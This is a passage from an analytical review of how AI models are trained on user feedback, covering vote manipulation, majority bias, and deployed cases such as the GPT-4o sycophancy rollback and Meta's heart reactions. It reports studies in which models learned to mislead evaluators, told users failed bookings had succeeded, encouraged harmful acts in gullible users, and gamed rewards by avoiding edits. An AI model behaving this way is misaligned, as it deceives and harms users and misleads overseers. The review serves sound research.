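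*3D Arena* (2025) describes these checks on a live site where people vote on computer-generated 3D objects. Voters have to log in, and the site flags anyone whose votes differ from the consensus more than chance would explain (p < 0.00001). It flagged 31 of 8,096 users. Some of the others may also have been dishonest, because the test is slow to detect people who only occasionally vote against the consensus on purpose. If the consensus choice wins 74% of votes, someone who always votes against it would cross the threshold after 9 votes. Someone who does so on every tenth vote and otherwise votes normally would typically need about 640. A looser threshold would flag more of these people, but also more honest voters with minority tastes.

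Developers can also limit the damage after hostile feedback has entered the data. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that an attack is less effective when the reward model and the assistant learn from separate data, so that the same hostile examples can't affect both.

None of this stops an attacker who can pay enough real people to vote, so a developer should also check what the assistant has learned. An ordinary check before release could miss the change, because Hillel and colleagues' manipulated models scored about as well as before on a standard test of general knowledge. It would be more useful to find the subjects on which a few accounts, or many new ones, supplied most of the feedback, train a second version without that feedback, and compare the two versions' answers on those subjects.

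## Errors that most users share

Comparing users' votes identifies an unreliable user only if most of the others are right. When most users make the same mistake, collecting more votes doesn't correct it.

Suppose users show an assistant business plans that each have a fatal flaw, then choose between an answer that praises the plan and one that points out the flaw. If each user independently prefers the praise 60% of the time, the majority vote of 11 users is wrong 75% of the time, and the majority vote of 101 users is wrong about 98% of the time. Reliability weights can't help, because every user is equally likely to be wrong.

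Suppose instead that 60% of users always prefer the praise and 40% never do. The vote on any one plan looks much the same, but the same 40% are right every time, so a developer who could identify them would have excellent training data. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the Dawid-Skene algorithm as "a popularity contest for labels". The algorithm takes the majority's choice as the truth, as it could with the 30 people who preferred longer answers, and treats the accurate users' votes as evidence for the opposite answer, unless most of the questions are ordinary ones on which both groups agree.

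Weighting users equally would do less harm than the Dawid-Skene algorithm. A reward model trained on a 60/40 split scores the praise only ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher, which reflects how many people disagreed. With 100 voters, Dawid-Skene assigns a probability of almost 1 to the praise being right, and its labels no longer show that anyone disagreed. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives another example of a simple majority vote beating Dawid-Skene, in which each person is an expert on one of two types of question and knows nothing about the other.

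### How training enlarges a shared bias

Reinforcement learning can turn even a gap of 0.41 into a large change in behavior. If τ, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of praise by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 60. An assistant that praised 10% of flawed plans before training would praise 87% of them afterwards.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, it becomes more common exactly when

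average of e^(r/τ) over agreeing answers > average of e^(r/τ) over correcting answers

where both averages are over the answers that the original model would write. If training is gentle (a large τ), this reduces to asking which kind of answer has the higher average reward. If training is strong, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score better on average.

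How much a model changes also depends on how it behaves before training. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident enough to ignore the user's opinion will hardly change. In the business example, an assistant that initially praised 0.1% of flawed plans would end up praising about 5%, which is far below 87% but still a large increase.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough to stop training from making sycophancy more common. In the example, the penalty would be 0.41. This works even when all users share the bias equally, because it corrects the score instead of relying on better voters. However, it doesn't remove any sycophancy the model started with, and a penalty on all agreement would also discourage the assistant from agreeing with users who are right, so the developer still needs a way to know when users are wrong.

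### Do people reward persuasive answers over correct ones?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested with real people whether training on approval makes a model better or only more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, the reward came either from people's evaluations of similar answers or from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, it came from two simple tests that stood in for human checking. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed the judgments:

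| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people approved | Evaluators who made more errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, evaluations of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

A few careless evaluators can't explain these results, since most of the group got worse. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before, so they would have scored well on a test of attentiveness. The trained models had become better at inventing plausible evidence and at writing faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. With the first type of reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers, which is worse than chance. But they had misjudged 42.9% before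 training, so the time limit already made the task very hard, and the effect might be smaller for people with more time.

Newer studies also find a gap between accuracy and approval, although few measure both on the same answers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement ended a factual test, which included repeated pressure to change its answers, with 81.9% correct, compared with 59.6% for the default. Participants still rated it less satisfying, at an average of 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41 for the default, and found it less respectful. Two versions instructed to be more agreeable scored no higher than the default, which already agreed with users often.

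The participants were discussing matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, so they weren't choosing wrong answers over right ones. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it. If the problem was tone, a developer could fix it without giving up accuracy.

People also like agreement when it concerns their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the same model again, even though those answers could harm their judgment. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to keep using the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say it understood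 them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Almost half chose a different assistant, so there may be a sizable group whose feedback is less biased, but one choice per person can't show whether the same people would resist flattery every time, as in the second business example.

*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) reports that the explanation style that improved people's accuracy most ranked only third in their preferences. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* reports that 300 people rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers.

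Preferring an AI's answer or a longer one isn't necessarily a mistake. According to the systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, AI answers tend to be longer than physicians', and patients often value the extra detail. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, which is an error only if the lawyer's advice was better.

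There is also evidence that users often recognize wrong answers. The 0.8-point gap Nahar and colleagues found between accuracy ratings for true and false answers held in all five conditions of their experiment. The gap was 0.93 points for people with a low need for cognitive closure (a desire for definite answers) and 0.72 for those with a high need, so some people are easier to mislead than others. People also don't always prefer an AI's style. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), they rated expert advice above AI advice on 9 of 10 measures, including readability.

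*But it sounded confident* reports that inaccuracy reduced people's trust in a chatbot's medical advice more than anything else the researchers varied, and that it made little difference whether the tone was confident or tentative. The finding about inaccuracy is stronger than the one about tone, which is weak because participants tended to see the chatbot as confident in both versions.

These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues. People may notice many errors in answers that nobody has optimized for approval, but training on approval favors the errors they miss. An error rate measured before training therefore likely understates how often feedback on later versions of the assistant will be wrong.

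### How much expertise protects people

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay participants to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs, with help from an AI. When a language model explained the AI's verdict, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points if the verdict was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. They gained 7.7 points overall because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. But on the other two, the same explanation pushed many people towards the same mistake. Votes from people who have all read the same persuasive answer are therefore not independent evidence about it.

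Wrong AI advice had little effect on the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians, but their task was different and much harder. They had to name the disease themselves, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. Medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that expertise helps. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead researcher Orson Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they know, while others can end up treating the explanation as part of the evidence.

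Experts make these errors too. When physicians saw the AI's verdict before making their own, more of them followed it, especially if it came with a language model's explanation. Another study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), reports both a benefit and a risk. Developers who use experts to check user feedback should therefore have them write down their own answers before reading the assistant's.

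Expert judgment is less clear-cut outside questions of fact. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. They looked for endorsement, meaning agreement with the poster's view of what caused the problem or who was in the wrong. On average, lay people found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement. Even with a checklist, a majority of about three lay raters found only 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked.

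However, the trained raters agreed with one another only moderately about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating about as well, at 0.41. Averaging removes some noise, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that endorsement is hard for anyone to judge. The study didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone.

### When only a few users are easy to exploit

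An error can also be common to only a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, who talked about personal problems, tried to book travel, or asked about politics or whether to do something risky.

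At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that the model could exploit, and it learned to exploit it within a few rounds. It encouraged violence and drug use in users who wanted encouragement. When a booking failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the failure and gave worse ratings when told about it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the personal-problems setting exploitable. These users' background information implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for supporting harmful plans. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in the 2% and behaved well with everyone else. The result held even when the background information didn't say that the exploitable users were gullible.

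Feedback from the other 98% of users didn't offset feedback from the exploitable 2% because the two groups were rating different conversations. If an assistant can recognize exploitable users from what they write, nearly all the feedback on conversations like theirs favors the harmful answer. Cutting these users' weight to a tenth would slow the training, but the feedback on those conversations would still favor that answer. To train the assistant away from it, the developer needs contrary evidence about the same conversations.

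The methods in earlier sections would probably not flag these users either. These users can be attentive, give the same rating each time, and prefer a stronger model's answer on ordinary questions. A model trained on their ratings would learn to predict those ratings. Each account belongs to a different, sincere person, so checks for fake accounts would find nothing. Even if a developer could identify these users, giving all their feedback a low weight would also discount their good judgments about recipes or code.

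Williams and colleagues tried two defenses. Mixing standard safety data into the training made little difference, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

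Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity could miss the problem, because the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original. When only 2% of users were exploitable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing much of the harmful behavior.

The experiments used only simulated users, who probably rewarded harm more consistently than real people would, and they don't measure how often this happens in products. But they show that the average quality of user feedback is a poor guide to its quality in the conversations where it matters most.

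### Evidence from outside the votes

One way to correct a shared error is to measure it against outside evidence. Suppose experts find the right answer for 200 of the flawed business plans, each with one user's vote. The developer can then estimate what share of users choose the praise, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and subtract the corresponding 0.41 from the score of similar flattery elsewhere. This correction works in both business examples.

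The other way is to find the accurate users, which works only in the second example. If each user has judged five pairs with known answers, keeping those who got at least three right would put fewer than 1% of users in the wrong group. In the first example, the same test would only separate lucky users from unlucky ones.

Outcomes that can be checked, such as whether a program runs or a booking went through, are the strongest evidence where they exist. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, their models became more accurate, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. But models can exploit a weak check too. After the programming models were trained with two simple tests, people approved their faulty programs more often. Most requests for advice have no such test, and a developer who relies on tests may neglect those requests.

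Asking users again later catches mistakes they have since discovered, such as a missing booking or a message they regret sending, but not false beliefs that nothing has corrected. Later answers also depend on who replies and on luck, since good advice can turn out badly. The assistant may even have changed the standard that people judge by. The finding in the title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* suggests that a flattering assistant can come to seem better because talking to other people has become less satisfying.

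The wording of the later question also matters. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) finds that people's stated reasons for wanting AI help with an email don't match the emails for which they prefer it. Asking users what happened after the advice is therefore safer than asking what kind of advice they like. Counting return visits can't replace that question, because people were more willing to return to the sycophantic model.

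Expert labels can catch factual errors that users never discover, and they are available before anyone acts on the advice. Their main drawback is cost. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers spent about 242 hours judging answers to legal tasks. A company can afford this for a sample of conversations. Part of the sample should come from users who seem vulnerable, since a random sample of 200 conversations would include only about four from a group that accounts for 2% of them. Experts' labels also reflect their own tastes, such as a preference for technical answers that beginners can't follow. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), the ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand, although only five physicians and ten lay people took part.

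A language model that applies a written standard is much cheaper and can check every conversation. In the study by Chi and colleagues, two such judges agreed with the average expert rating of endorsement at kappas of 0.63 and 0.65, well above the 0.41 for the average lay rating. But the quality of model judges varies. In *HealMed* (2026), a model's scores for medical answers on a five-point scale were within one point of experts' scores for 95.6% of answers in Thai but only 64.4% in Japanese. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) finds that a model judge relied too much on similarity to the reference answer's wording and often missed errors of context.

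Models also share errors with one another, so using several judges may not help. When models got a question wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reviews earlier work that found model judges prefer long answers and their own output. Many users also prefer long answers, and a judge with the same bias would reinforce theirs.

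### Who may overrule a user?

Relying on experts or written standards means that someone other than the user decides which answer was better for the user. This is easy to defend when the user has missed a fact, such as the flaw in a business plan, but harder when the user wanted comfort. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be right when someone has been treated unfairly, so a blanket rule against it would sometimes make the assistant doubt people who have good reason to be angry. A company could also dismiss inconvenient complaints by claiming that experts know better.

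Developers can leave more of the decision to users by showing a sample of them the expert's reason and asking them to choose again. If most change their minds, their first votes were mistakes by their own standard, and the developer has grounds for correcting similar votes. If they understand the reason and still prefer their first choice, the expert probably has a different goal, and the users' votes should keep their weight unless the answer could harm someone else.

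A fluent explanation can also lead people to abandon a correct judgment, as happened with the photographs of skin. The developer should therefore give a second group an equally fluent explanation for the wrong answer, and count a change of mind as evidence only if the true explanation persuades clearly more people than the false one.

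## What deployed assistants show

Companies have disclosed little about how they train on feedback from their own products. They mostly describe weighting a whole signal, such as all thumbs ratings or all heart reactions, and filtering individual examples. Only one developer discussed here describes weighting feedback by user, and its weights correct for how active users are, not how reliable. The published results are therefore much better evidence about whether user feedback helps than about whether weighting users helps.

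### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. The new version flattered people, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

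OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2, it added that the update had not only introduced the reward signal from thumbs ratings but also changed how the assistant used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It doesn't disclose what the primary signal was or how much weight the thumbs ratings received.

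A new signal can weaken an old one without outvoting it. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points below an honest one on the primary reward, but 1 point above it on a reward model trained on thumbs. If the developer adds the thumbs with a weight of w, the honest answer leads by 0.5 − w. With τ at 0.1 and even odds before training, the results are:

| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer's lead | Flattering answers after training |
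| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 12% |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 73% |

With a weight of 0.3, the honest answer still has the higher total score, but flattery is about 18 times as common as it would be without the thumbs ratings.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and reports no test that removed only the thumbs signal. Each change had looked beneficial individually. Some of the trouble may also have started before the update. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which reprints a New York Times report, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who said the chatbot understood them as no person had. The Decoder, which summarizes the same reporting, adds that the March version also had sycophancy problems. The thumbs signal probably didn't create the problem, though it may have made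 it worse.

OpenAI had A/B tested the update on a small share of users before the full release. An A/B test gives some people the new version and others the old one, then compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they use the product. The results were favorable, but OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs ratings, so a bias in those ratings would have raised the score in both training and the test.

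The warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. In OpenAI's account, some of them said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, however, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against the release. In both accounts, OpenAI put the test results ahead of the testers' doubts. The company later called this the wrong decision.

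It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more influence and let some volunteers try new versions early. None of these changes involves giving some users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings more weight than others'.

OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if the company has a good measure of it. According to The Decoder, the flattering version had done well in A/B tests because people came back more often, so using return visits as the measure would have favored the same update.

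### Hearts at Meta AI

Meta's experiment with hearts is the clearest public test of weighting a feedback signal. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
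| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means going from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128, which is well beyond chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a p-value of 0.034. The researchers treated every prompt as independent, although one person can write many prompts and may give hearts freely or never. If this raised the variance by even 17%, the 9.7% increase would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

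In Han and colleagues' results, the 28% gain came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score, although they say in their introduction that it came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". At a weight of 0.1 the drop was about 4%, and they consider that version the better balance.

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye more often. When the reward for hearts had a weight of 0.3, the assistant sometimes said goodbye at every turn to a person typing gibberish. At a weight of 0.1, the researchers report no visible exploitation of the reward, but goodbyes still nearly tripled. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

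Weighting users by reliability would have done little about this, because the people who gave those hearts were presumably attentive and sincere. They may well have liked the conversation that was ending, and the mistake was to interpret their hearts as approval of the goodbye.

The researchers had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with user retention. New users whose rate of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These correlations don't show that an assistant trained to earn hearts keeps more users, because people who already like a product will both react warmly and return.

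The reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts closely predicted the change in hearts from real users, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the assistant. The model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues regarded it as useful mainly for tone. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The reward model sometimes gave proper refusals low scores, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. The team tried removing such examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they kept the examples and relied on a separate safety reward, with its own prompts, to offset them. The safety figures suggest that it did so only in part.

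Han and colleagues suggest that future work count hearts only when an answer already scores high on helpfulness. Adding the rewards together lets a charming but useless reply offset its low helpfulness score with hearts. The proposed rule would prevent this while still letting the assistant choose the warmer of two useful answers.

### Why Meta's social chatbots use reactions only for ranking

Meta's later project used feedback more cautiously. Nie and colleagues trained chatbots that play characters created by Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger users. They built models to predict several user reactions, including a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. They concluded that four biases made these predictive models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

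The first problem is timing. People often give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so a model trained on these ratings learns to give long answers instead of asking useful questions. Thumbs-up ratings also cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT, and it probably also caused the farewells in the hearts experiment.

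Another bias comes from differences between topics. Suppose romantic role-play and image requests are equally common, and 90% of ratings on role-play are thumbs-up but only 50% on image requests. A model that scores answers by topic alone will rank a random liked answer above a random disliked one 74% of the time, counting ties as half, even though its scores don't reflect the quality of the answers. When training compares answers to the same prompt, a fixed bonus for the topic cancels out, but the model has still learned little about which answer is better.

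The last bias is that a user's reaction to a message also reflects earlier parts of the conversation. Someone who has enjoyed the first ten messages may like a mediocre eleventh.

All four biases can arise even when every user is honest and attentive. Giving careful users more weight wouldn't remove them, because careful users also wait for the final answer before clicking and rate some topics more warmly. The developer has to correct for topic and stage of the conversation instead.

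Nie and colleagues cite the failed release of version 12 as a further reason for caution. Their reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement depth (how much active users engage) fell by 2.9%, while engagement breadth (how regularly people engage) rose by just 0.05%. The previous version had raised depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.47%.

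The researchers blame overfitting, because version 12 had learned to score well on a reward model in ways that didn't please people. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and try to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%. This limit is a rule of thumb based on a few releases.

Version 12 is weaker evidence against user reactions than it first appears, because the win rates seem to come from preference models, which learn from paid raters' choices, including choices about users' conversations. Nie and colleagues don't say how much the reaction models contributed to the failure. Version 12 does show that a reward model can mislead a developer even when trained raters supply the labels.

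Meta's solution was to use the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user continues as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. For each prompt, a model writes several candidates, the reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Without that cut-off, choosing the best of ten candidates can make any type of answer at most ten times as common, however extreme its score. Reinforcement learning with a small τ has no comparable limit. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.85 points made one style about 5,000 times as common as the other.

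The limit applies only to a single round. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four answers, but repeated this over roughly 10,000 steps, which gave the farewells time to become more common.

Ranking can also favor bad behavior if the signal rewards it. In an earlier experiment, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained models on 3.1 million messages from users of the chatbot BlenderBot. Each model predicted one kind of reaction and picked the best of 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for controversial or unfriendly content:

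| Signal used to pick the reply | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| The user replies at all | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user replies with 20 words or more | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| The user replies joyfully, with 5 words or more | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

Two of these signals clearly improved the chatbot without any training data labeled by paid raters. Whether the user replied at all was useless as a guide to quality, and Pang and colleagues suggest that this signal favored messages that provoked people into answering. Meta's social chatbots use a similar signal, whether the user continues the conversation, but only alongside the raters' preference model.

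Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public improved both measures of engagement. It is unclear how much the reactions contributed, because the releases also included new features such as image generation, and paid raters' preferences were the main reward. In one A/B test, training on prompts from recent conversations raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% compared with training on prompts from older versions' conversations. Users' conversations can evidently be useful for training even if the developer ignores the ratings in them.

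### Reward models trained on conversation logs

*WildReward* tests whether a developer could do without paid raters. Its training data came from conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with language models, though the project isn't a deployed assistant.

Most of the work was deciding which messages to discard. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, defaulting to neutral without strong evidence. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

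The researchers then relabeled a neutral message as positive if the user showed approval within two turns of it on a similar subject. This added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29%. They checked 20 of these by hand and agreed with 90% of the new labels. After correcting the complaints about proper refusals, they dropped everything that remained neutral. Each step sets weights on examples without using a user's record.

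The reward model learns the four remaining levels in order, with 1 for rejection and 4 for satisfaction. It estimates the chance that the true level y is above each cut-off, and its score is the expected level:

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this number means the same thing for different prompts, so a developer could use one cut-off for all of them.

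The 8-billion-parameter version was right 69.7% of the time on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether attractive style misleads a reward model. The best of eight conventional reward models reached 62.8%. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight. Although it had learned from real users' replies, it ranked in the middle of the group at predicting which answer people had preferred, with a score of 62.5%.

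The researchers also used *WildReward* to train an assistant. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters generated eight answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, and the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest became a preference pair for DPO. The assistant's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 55.7% to 63.5%. With ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, it rose only to 57.7%. This is good evidence that ordinary conversations contain a usable training signal. The comparison with ArmoRM is less informative because *WildReward* started from the newer Qwen3 model and ArmoRM from Llama 3, which may explain some of the advantage.

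Correcting 572 refusal labels had a large effect here, whereas filtering did little for Meta's hearts. Filtering only removes examples, so it can't teach the reward model that refusing was right, as a corrected label does. With hearts, every refusal the filter misses also still counts against refusing, because answers that draw no heart are treated as negative examples.

One of the project's experiments compared training sets of equal size, some with ten times as many distinct users as others. The sets with more users consistently produced better reward models. This fits the earlier calculation in which labels from one person partly repeat each other, and it supports limiting how much any one user contributes. However, more users probably also brought more varied prompts, which alone could explain the gain. The experiment didn't test ranking users by reliability, so it doesn't support doing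 that.

### Coding tools that learn from acceptance

Coding tools get far more feedback than chatbots because programmers have to accept or ignore each suggestion to keep working. Cursor's Tab feature, which handles over 400 million requests a day, predicts a programmer's next edit and inserts it when they press Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the feature on whether programmers accept or ignore its suggestions.

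In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best when it makes only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The rewards weight each type of response, so that one acceptance offsets three rejections. Changing these weights changes how often the tool interrupts. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

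The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer to dismiss. The benefit is real but smaller than readers might infer from the 28% figure.

GitHub got similar numbers without using acceptance as a reward. It says its next edit suggestions come from a model trained on editing sessions by internal volunteers and then on grades from a large language model. GitHub uses acceptance by ordinary users to choose between candidate models in A/B tests. The May 2025 release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions with a 23.2% higher acceptance rate, and the November release showed another 24.5% fewer with a 26.5% higher rate. The products and starting points differ, so these results can't establish which method is better. But a higher acceptance rate alone can't show the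 value of training on acceptance, since GitHub's rate rose without it.

An assistant can also raise its acceptance rate by making trivial suggestions. GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that it originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple completions. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. A programmer who accepts a suggestion and deletes it a minute later has in effect withdrawn the approval. Tracking what stays is an easy way to check the reliability of a single label without estimating the person's reliability.

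Checks of this kind are harder to build for an agent that does larger tasks. Part of the reward for Cursor's agent Composer depends on the edits it makes. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The number of edits would have fallen steeply if the team hadn't noticed and changed the reward. In Meta's social chatbots, by contrast, thumbs feedback had discouraged clarifying questions. So even if users feel the same way about questions, their feedback can encourage too many or too few, depending on how the developer turns it into a reward.

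In Cursor's A/B test of an improved Composer, 2.28% more of its edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

Augment Code, another maker of coding tools, trained a reward model on how developers edit code as they work. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) reports that this improved the company's code completion about as much as doubling the size of the model. Augment Code later attributed a gain of 1.3% to this method, 1.5% to a better base model, and 2.6% to showing the model the programmer's recent edits, which gave it more information about the task.

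### Weights on individual users

*InitGen* (2026) gives the only account of weighting by user. It describes a deployed assistant that suggests ways to start a conversation and learns from clicks using KTO. Very active users supply a large share of those clicks, so the developers weight each sample by how active the user is, which reduces the imbalance. They added this weighting to the previous version of their model and report a positive result in an A/B test with real users.

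This is direct evidence that correcting for heavy use can improve a product, but it isn't evidence about reliability, because a careful heavy user and a careless one would get the same weight. Imbalance also comes from how readily people click, not only from how active they are. In one of *InitGen*'s comparisons, people who had clicked more often than average in the past saw 23% of the suggestions and made 43% of the clicks.

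The disclosed weights, or their absence, are as follows:

| System | On examples | On users | On the whole signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update | Not disclosed | None disclosed | Thumbs added, weight not disclosed |
| Meta AI | Hearts oversampled | None disclosed | 0, 0.1 or 0.3 |
| Meta's social chatbots | Filters and a cap per character | None disclosed | Extra score when ranking candidates |
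| *WildReward* | Neutral replies dropped, refusal labels corrected | None disclosed | Only signal |
| Cursor Tab | 0.75 if accepted, −0.25 if rejected | None disclosed | Not disclosed |
| *InitGen* | One further weighting factor | By activity | Not disclosed |

Some developers exclude users for reasons unrelated to reliability. Augment Code trains only on data from its own staff and people who opt in, and GitHub's editing sessions came from volunteers inside the company, so everyone else has a weight of zero. The included users may be more careful than the average customer, but they may also write different code. Neither company reports testing how this selection affected its model.

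None of these developers describes giving some people's feedback more weight because it is more accurate, though they may do so privately. Companies have good reason to keep such a system secret, since publishing the rules would help anyone trying to earn a high reliability score. OpenAI gave no figures for its weights even when explaining a failure. The closest public test on real ratings is the one on Meta's BlenderBot 3, where removing suspect users raised a reward model's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Nobody has reported whether a gain of that size improves the resulting assistant.

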